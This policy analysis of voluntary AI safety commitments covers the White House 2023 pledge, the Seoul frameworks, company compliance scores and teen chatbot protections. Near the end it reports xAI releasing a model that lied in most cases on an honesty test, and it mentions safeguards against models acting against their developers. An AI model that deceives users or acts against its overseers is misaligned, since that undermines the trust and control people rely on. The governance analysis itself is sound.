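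This distinction matters a lot for voluntary commitments on AI. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but there is no comparable public record of how hard a company tried to make its model misbehave, or of what it did about the results. The chemical studies were possible only because a law required companies to publish their emissions, and King and Lenox said a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

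### A model of safety promises in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study promises between competing AI developers. In the model, pairs of teams race for a large prize. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. In the main example, a team that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast as one that takes them. The race lasts about 100 rounds, and the prize is worth 10,000, compared with the few units a team can earn from sales each round. A team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

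The best outcome for the teams depends on the chance of disaster. If it is below about 33%, two careless teams do better on average than two careful ones, because their extra speed makes up for the disasters. If it is above about 78%, teams are better off being careful and choose safety without being told to. In between, both teams would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to go faster than the other.

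Punishing every careless team would solve the dilemma, but it would also slow down races in which the teams would do better to take the risk. Han and colleagues therefore let two teams agree to be careful, and penalize only a team that breaks the agreement, by slowing it down. A team that refuses to agree can take risks without punishment.

Some teams in the model make no promise and are either always careful or always careless. Others promise and then cheat. Among the teams that keep their promises, some punish cheats, even though punishing also harms them, and others leave the punishing to someone else. Teams copy the strategies of those that do well. When the chance of disaster was low, the openly careless teams took over. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the teams that kept their promises and punished cheats won.

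Without sanctions, a team can gain by making a false promise, because its opponent is careful and therefore slower. Some cheats survived when punishing them set the punisher back a lot and did them little extra harm. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. The winning teams in the dilemma range were also careful only with partners who had made the same promise, and raced carelessly against everyone else, so refusing to promise gave a team no advantage over them.

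Most political promises by AI companies, however, carry no legal penalty if broken, and a company usually makes them to the public rather than to a named competitor who will retaliate if it cheats. The model gives a reason to expect weak results from such promises.

The model is a poor guide to how much risk society should accept, because in it a disaster makes the careless team lose its winnings but harms no one else. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable in exchange for speed. If the disaster were an attack that killed people outside the company, the range in which carelessness was "best" would be much smaller and might disappear. The model is also a simulation that uses numbers the researchers chose, so it can show how promises might work but not how often real companies keep them.

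### Chatbots and teenagers

The measures AI companies took for teenagers in 2025 and 2026 are a useful case for the forestalling theory, because lawsuits, worried parents and politicians all pressed for similar things at about the same time. The two companies at the centre were Character.AI, which runs an app where people talk to invented characters, and OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant that many teenagers use for homework and some use for company or advice.

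- October 2024: lawsuit against Character.AI by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide
- December 2024: further lawsuit by two Texas families, and Character.AI's announcement of a separate model for teenagers
- 26 August 2025: lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, and OpenAI's first promise of parental controls
- 11 September 2025: inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, into seven companies' chatbots
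- 16 September 2025: US Senate hearing with testimony from bereaved parents, and OpenAI's announcement of age prediction
- 29 September 2025: launch of parental controls for ChatGPT
- 13 October 2025: signing of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots
- 28 October 2025: introduction of the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors
- 29 October 2025: Character.AI's announcement that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November
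- 1 January 2026: SB 243's entry into force
- 20 January 2026: start of the wide release of age prediction in ChatGPT

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

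The parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued, 16 days before the FTC opened its inquiry and three weeks before the Senate hearing, so neither of those later events can have caused the promise. OpenAI more likely acted out of fear of liability and of the publicity around the case.

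AI companies were also under political pressure at the time. Earlier in August, a senator had opened an investigation of Meta after Reuters reported that its internal rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The day before the lawsuit, 44 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. OpenAI could reasonably have expected more such pressure. The timing suggests that the lawsuit was the main cause, but political pressure could also have contributed.

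Parents' demand is a weaker explanation of the timing. Parents had wanted such controls on other services for years, and teenagers had used ChatGPT since soon after its launch in 2022. Nothing suggests that parents suddenly began to want controls in the last week of August 2025. Many may have learned of a danger they hadn't considered from the lawsuit, in which case the lawsuit had its effect partly by increasing demand. OpenAI may instead have been building the controls for months and announced them early. A launch about a month after the promise fits that explanation quite well.

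Age prediction has a closer link to politics. The system estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18 and applies stricter settings if they seem to be. OpenAI announced it on the morning of the Senate hearing, so the hearing very likely affected the date. The hearing is weaker evidence of why OpenAI built the system, because the announcement alone was enough to give the company something to tell senators, and wide release took another four months.

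SB 243 doesn't fully explain why OpenAI adopted age prediction. Many of the law's protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that wanted to do only what the law required might prefer not to find out. OpenAI chose to identify teenagers, which probably gave it more duties under the law. It may have done so because it feared further lawsuits, wanted to forestall a stricter rule such as the GUARD Act's compulsory age checks, or was really concerned for teenagers, but the dates don't show which.

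Character.AI's decision is the best candidate for an attempt to forestall regulation, because it went well beyond what the law required. SB 243 lets minors use companion chatbots, but the company stopped offering them open-ended conversations one day after senators introduced a bill that would have forced it to do something similar. The company must have planned the change before then, but it could have known the bill was coming, since sponsors talk about bills before they introduce them. California's governor had also just vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots and promised to work on the subject again in 2026, so the company still faced the threat of tougher rules after SB 243 passed.

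The company said it acted partly because of news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its filters work. This statement is better evidence than the dates alone, because a company under criticism would usually prefer to present such a decision as entirely its own idea. The company also gave up some business, though perhaps not much, since its chief executive said that fewer than a tenth of users gave their age as under 18.

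Lawsuits can explain part of the decision too. In its first year of litigation, Character.AI made smaller changes, such as the separate model for teenagers and a weekly report for parents. It took the much larger step only when Congress, the FTC and California were all active, which suggests that political pressure also contributed. But the legal risk had grown too. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, and more families sued in September. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with several families.

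Liability was probably the main reason OpenAI introduced parental controls. Political pressure probably led OpenAI to announce age prediction sooner and helped push Character.AI further than lawsuits had, though the claim about Character.AI deserves moderate confidence at best. From 2026 onwards, SB 243 makes the two pressures harder to separate because the law gives families a new right to sue.

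The forestalling model's main prediction remains untested here, because the political threat has not clearly gone away. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child-safety laws from the federal preemption it proposed. A company that expected the federal government to override other state rules therefore still had reason to keep its measures for teenagers.

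## The 2023 White House commitments and what companies did about them

On 21 July 2023, the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024, after launching AI features. Wang and colleagues describe the commitments as the first major ones that top AI companies made to governments. They are a useful case for the forestalling theory because the Biden administration said at the time that binding rules would follow, and the next administration dropped that plan.

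### What the companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) is a short document that lists eight promises:

1. Red-team models, using both staff and outsiders, for risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication (a model making copies of itself) and bias.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.
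3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a company produces by training a model and needs in order to run it, against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and visual content.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
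8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help workers, students and citizens to benefit from it and understand it.

Companies already had commercial reasons to do some of this. The signatories agreed that thorough red-teaming was "essential for building successful products". They also promised safeguards against disloyal staff as strong as those for their most valuable trade secrets. A company that depends on a model for revenue would want to guard it that well anyway, so this promise may have added little. Customer demand does much less to explain why a company would test whether a model can copy itself, or publish the results of attempts to make it misbehave.

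Few of these commitments were easy to check. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The White House also didn't define what would count as keeping a promise. For example, the companies agreed to "protecting children", which could mean blocking abusive images, limiting young children's use of chatbots, or many other things.

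### Which models the promises covered, and for how long

In the July version, promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market. The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of models a new one would have to surpass. Existing products were therefore exempt, and a company could keep releasing weaker models without testing them. This limit affected five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, security of weights, rewards for finding flaws, content marking and public reports.

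The July scope would have covered almost no models from a company well behind the leaders. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most advanced model. A company with a mediocre model then had to test a better one, even if the new model was still far from the frontier. Neither version covered a new model slightly weaker than the company's best, though such a model might be cheaper and reach far more people.

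The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but they didn't say which jurisdiction's regulations would count. The EU has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 covers some of the same issues, so a company could argue that its promise has already expired. No court or agency has an obvious role in settling that argument.

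The government openly threatened regulation. The White House's July 2023 fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced that the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". These statements fit two explanations. The companies may have hoped that good behaviour would make the coming rules milder, as the forestalling model predicts. Or the administration may have accepted promises because it could not get a law through Congress, a possibility Lyon raised about environmental agreements. Congress has still not passed a comparable law, which gives some support to the second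 explanation, although nobody could be sure in July 2023 that it would not pass one.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough check on the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven per commitment, each taken word for word from the White House text. For red-teaming, they asked whether the company tested its models internally, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered all the kinds of risk in the text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

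They counted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as system cards, blog posts and policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest until it reached a decision. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

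OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53% in one version of the paper and 52% in the published abstract. The results for each commitment are more informative than the overall ranking because they show which kinds of promises companies kept.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
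|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every kind of risk |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic documented sharing with the government |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 companies scored zero |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | 8 companies scored zero |
| Content marking | 92% | 8 companies got full marks by default because they made no audio or image models |
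| Public reports | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection documented giving their trust and safety teams real power |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

For the model weights score, a company could earn one point each for describing security measures for its weights, having a programme to detect disloyal staff, and limiting access to people who needed it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, so the 16 companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%. The paper also gives an average of 23%, or 11 of 48, because Palantir gets all three points by default in its tables for not building frontier models.

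Under the commitment on public reports, all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for publishing safety evaluations, even though the pledge asked for both in the same paragraph. Wang and colleagues attribute the reporting of capabilities to market forces, which is surely right, since a company has to tell buyers what its model does. The gap suggests that signing the pledge had a weaker effect than the wish to sell, although writing up a safety evaluation also takes more work than listing a model's abilities.

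### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month as the pledge, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Membership in the Forum may have directly raised companies' scores a little. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help members keep voluntary commitments, and belonging to it earned companies most of the points for sharing information about risks. But its members would probably have scored well anyway, because they are among the largest AI developers, with the most staff to write documentation and the most scrutiny from journalists.

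The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July group's business better. Inflection signed in July but never joined the Forum, and it scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but the July group's lead comes entirely from Forum members, which makes it less likely that signing early had much effect of its own.

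### What the scores leave open

A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing, or only that it published nothing. Apart from promising public reports, the companies had not agreed to tell the public how they were meeting their commitments. Salesforce, for instance, scored zero on red-teaming although it had reported 19 internal exercises, because it had not shown that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Adobe lost the point for internal red-teaming for a similar reason. The low score for the security of model weights deserves particular caution, since a company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves.

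A company could earn a point even if the pledge had not changed what it did. The study scored only signatories and had no baseline from before July 2023. Its automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so a practice that a company started that spring could count as evidence that it kept its promise. The scores therefore measure only whether companies documented behaviour that fits the commitments.

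Some of the points were generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. Apple's score is harsh, because the company had only about five months between signing and the cut-off.

Assessors can also disagree about the same programme. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because it had extended its bug bounty to problems with its models. But in July 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bounty excluded such problems, citing Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. OpenAI may have changed the programme between the two assessments, or the assessors may have used different criteria. One disputed point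 makes little difference to a score out of 30, but many of the indicators could be disputed in the same way.

### What came before the pledge and what came after

Red-teaming predates the pledge. OpenAI had outside experts try to misuse GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the pledge. The pledge could still have widened the practice, for example by including tests of self-replication.

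A year later there was little sign of that. According to Transformer, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a step towards self-replication. An OpenAI employee had told the Washington Post that the company squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If that is accurate, the promise did little to restrain a company in a hurry. It isn't clearly a breach, though, because the commitments set no minimum for how long or how thoroughly a company must test.

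Three other measures came during or after July 2023 and have a better claim to be additional:

- The Frontier Model Forum. The companies promised to set up or join a forum, and four of them founded one within the month. An association takes longer than that to plan, so they had probably been working on it while they negotiated the pledge. The promise may then have described a decision they had already made. But the prospect of regulation could have prompted both, since an industry body is useful for dealing with governments.
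- Rewards for finding flaws in AI models. In 2024 Anthropic extended its bug bounty to "universal" jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different topics, and Adobe extended its own programme to Firefly, its image generator. Both followed the pledge, but by then bounties were already common in software security and the companies had new products to protect.
- Testing by the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body, direct access to their models. All 16 signatories also joined a consortium that the institute ran. Politics is the main cause here almost by definition, because the companies could not have made these arrangements without a government that wanted them. Whether the 2023 pledge mattered, or only the institute's later request, is harder to tell.

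The bounties show that a company can keep a promise without achieving most of its purpose. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the wording was so loose that a programme could arguably comply while excluding many problems with models. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not pay for jailbreaks or for showing that a model would help with misuse, even though the White House had given "unsafe behaviors" as an example of what the rewards were for. Adding an AI product to an existing bounty for software bugs costs little, while paying strangers for every successful jailbreak could be expensive and embarrassing.

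MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern when it asked the seven original signatories about their progress after a year. Six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reports. The companies made more progress on work their own engineers could do alone than on commitments that exposed them to outsiders.

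Defenders of the pledge also had a reasonable case. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments are faster and more flexible than legislation, and that they let officials see an early version of a policy before making it compulsory. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president, said the commitments had been a foundation for later work with governments around the world. If later laws copied the pledge and bound companies more tightly, it could have mattered a good deal even though it changed little in its first year. But Amazon had itself signed the pledge, and lawmakers might have written much the same rules anyway.

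### After the government changed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It made part of the pledge mandatory by requiring companies that trained the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The Biden White House evidently didn't think the order had replaced the voluntary commitments, since it signed Apple up to them nine months later. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the commitments remained in place because they were never part of it.

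The revocation left the federal government with promises and no general duty behind them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged voluntary commitments the weakest design, although they were the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems. These are one analyst's ratings. The paper defines accountability as requiring that outsiders can see what a company does, that some competent body can make it explain itself, and that the body can impose consequences. The 2023 commitments provided a little of the first and none of the other two. A signatory that dropped a practice in 2025 therefore risked little more than bad publicity, at least as far as the White House was concerned.

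The scores from Wang and colleagues can't show whether any company did so, because their evidence ends three weeks before the revocation. The best record of what happened next is Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which lists the company's voluntary commitments and survives in several versions. Wang and colleagues recommended that page as a model for other companies. Anthropic may not be typical, though, because a company that volunteers such a record is probably more inclined than most to keep its promises.

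In March 2025 the commitments disappeared from Anthropic's website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) credited the discovery to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that nothing of substance had changed, that Anthropic still intended to honour the commitments and that it would correct the page. By 28 August 2025 Anthropic again listed the White House pledge among its eight voluntary commitments.

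The pledge was removed about six weeks after the revocation, so the motive may have been political. A company might not want to advertise a promise to the previous president. An editing mistake is also plausible, because Anthropic had been combining its separate pledges into a single framework. The pledge's return also fits Clark's account fairly well. But public criticism may have led Anthropic to restore it. If so, a watchdog group can apply some of the pressure that the White House had stopped applying.

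Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than what it listed. In July 2026, eighteen months after the revocation, the company reported that it was continuing practices it had pledged, including internal and external red-teaming, bug bounties, membership of the Frontier Model Forum and a system card for each new family of models. It also still worked with the US government's testing body, which the Trump administration had kept but renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with organisations outside its membership.

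Anthropic did loosen its practice on training with user data. According to an archived version of the page, it did not train its models on users' prompts or the models' replies by default. By July 2026 the company told customers that they could opt out of such training, which suggests that the default had changed for at least some of them. The 2023 signatories had promised to work on "advancing privacy", but that phrase is too vague for the change to clearly break the promise. A more specific pledge would at least have forced the company to explain the change. The likely reason is commercial, since conversations with users are valuable for improving a model.

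Anthropic's record is moderately good evidence that the company had reasons besides the Biden White House to keep these measures. It is much weaker evidence that those reasons were conviction or customer demand, because other governments were applying pressure by then. Anthropic's August 2025 page, which lists the commitments that each group of measures serves, also supports this assessment. For testing, security and public reports, it cites an international code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies and, for much of the testing and reporting, the commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The 2023 White House pledge appears only in the list at the end.

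## The Seoul commitments and the publication of safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments that Anthropic cites for much of its testing and reporting. They go further than the White House pledge because each company agreed to decide in advance how much risk it would accept, and to stop if it could not keep a model's risk below that level.

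Sixteen organisations signed the Seoul commitments at first, and four more had joined by February 2025. The signatories were more international than those of the White House commitments, and included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

### What the companies promised

The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, a 2025 paper of that title, dates to 10–11 February 2025 in Paris. In the copy of the text kept by AGORA, they promised to:

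1. Assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they chose them.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below it.
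5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this.
6. Assign staff and resources to it.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out these promises, except where that would increase risk or give away too much sensitive commercial information.
8. Explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play in assessing the risks.

The Seoul commitments also repeated the substance of the eight White House promises, and so extended those promises to companies that had not signed the 2023 pledge, such as xAI, Mistral and Samsung.

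A threshold usually describes something a model could help a person do. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached it would need stronger protection against theft and misuse.

The fourth promise is the strongest. It is also the hardest to check, because the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges how much risk remains. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they didn't assign anyone outside the company to do so. They also kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publicly explain why.

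### Who published a framework, and when

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps an index of safety frameworks. An early version, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed eleven companies soon after the Paris summit, and the index had added only Nvidia by December 2025. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* has a March 2026 copy of the index with dates for five of the companies, and the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the years for Naver and Amazon.

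| Signatory | First framework | Later versions or remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 2.0 in October 2024, 3.0 in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2 in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, just before the summit | Version 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 |
| Magic | 2024 | Joined after the first sixteen |
| Naver | 2024 | |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Second version by mid-2026 |
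| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Fuller version in August 2025 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42 | Early 2025 | |
| Nvidia | By May 2025 | Joined after the first sixteen |
| Samsung | None of the promised kind | Published a framework for AI that runs on devices |
| IBM | None of the promised kind | Summarised its existing practices |
| 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None by December 2025 | 01.AI and Minimax joined after the first sixteen |

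The Seoul commitments can't explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, describes the commitments as inspired by those three documents, so the governments were asking other companies to copy what these three already did. Politics may still have affected when the three companies published. OpenAI published its framework the month after the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind may have wanted its own ready for Seoul.

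The deadline is a much better explanation for the companies that followed. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit opened, and Microsoft published two days before. xAI's February draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. This is the clearest case, because a company has little reason to publish an unfinished policy except to meet a deadline.

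Companies then stopped publishing new frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in May 2025, and METR still counted twelve in December. This is what one would expect if the summit had been the main source of pressure and the remaining signatories had seen that missing the deadline had few consequences for them.

These dates suggest that the Seoul commitments caused at most nine companies to publish a framework. Seventeen of the twenty signatories had no framework at the time of the summit, and nine of those later published one. The true number is probably lower. Magic may have joined because it already had a policy, and the EU was drafting its Code of Practice in the same months, which gave companies with European customers another reason to prepare. The commitments probably led most of the nine to publish sooner,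 but some of them would have written a framework eventually.

A comparison group is hard to find because nearly every leading developer outside China signed. Signing made no visible difference in China. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which didn't sign. Chinese developers also had their own set of voluntary commitments, which may have mattered more to them than a promise to two foreign governments.

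A company without a published framework may still have a private one, though that would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish. Mistral, for instance, signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

### What the frameworks contain

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks each of the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights.

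Fewer companies included the main elements of the Seoul commitments. Nine frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories had published a framework with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Three of those six already had a framework before Seoul.

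METR also found that only seven frameworks commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. A threshold does little good if weak tests make a dangerous model look harmless.

METR recorded whether an element was present, but not how good it was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks in more detail. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%, and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

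The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies, some of which hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, on evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks.

| Company | METR's elements, out of 9 | SaferAI's score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's grade for frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
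| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No framework | Not graded | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

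The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul averaged 29% in SaferAI's grading, compared with 16% for the nine that published theirs later. A deadline can evidently get companies to publish, but the most detailed policies mostly came from companies that had already decided to write them. G42 is a partial exception, although SaferAI helped to write its framework.

SaferAI's scores make the frameworks look worse than they are, because its criteria describe what mature industries do after decades of practice, and no AI company comes close to that. A better test is to compare each framework with the best that companies have already written. A company that adopted the best passage on each criterion from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap in governance, where companies could borrow practices such as risk committees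 and internal audits from banks and airlines.

Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". This is a serious weakness given the Seoul text, because nobody can establish that a company has exceeded its risk limit if the limit isn't clearly defined.

The two gradings aren't fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. They also measure somewhat different things. SaferAI graded only what the frameworks commit companies to, so its grades don't reflect how careful a company is in practice or whether it keeps its commitments. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI, and its overall grade, though not its grade for frameworks, depends partly on whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit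 superintelligence.

### Disputes over whether companies kept their promises

A company can find the wording of its framework inconvenient soon after publishing it. The version xAI published in August 2025 had an unusually clear rule that the company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding models often do.

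OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this classification required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide who was right before the release.

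The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 but didn't publish a system card until about three weeks later, a delay it explained by calling the release experimental. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks.

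The Seoul text partly supports each side. The signatories promised to assess a model before releasing it and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but they set no deadline for the report. If Google tested the model first, as it said, a late system card doesn't clearly break either promise. The critics have a stronger case about the purpose of the commitments, since a report published weeks after release can't help anyone decide whether the release was wise.

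When Google eventually published its report, it disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Google sets these warnings to go off before a model reaches the capability level it considers dangerous, so passing the threshold did not in itself require the company to hold the model back. But people had been using the model for several weeks without knowing that the warning had gone off.

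A related argument followed in February 2026, when Google released an improved version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had run further tests, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. Gallagher suspects that the improved mode ran on a new, unannounced model, but infers this from timing, as Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Google's second answer may well be true, but outsiders had no report to check it against.

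Independent reviews could settle some of these arguments. *Third-party compliance reviews* notes that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. A reviewer could see the test results and the dates of staff decisions, but would still struggle to enforce vague wording.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks could hurt a company's business most, and companies began to qualify it soon after the Paris deadline. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

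Google DeepMind made a comparable change in September 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of its framework allows the company to justify releasing a model by showing that it adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released. This is reasonable in a single case, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, withholding an equally capable one protects few people. But the same reasoning can gradually lower standards at every company. Each may release a model only slightly riskier than its rivals' latest, and after several rounds all their models could be far riskier than those they would have refused to release at the start.

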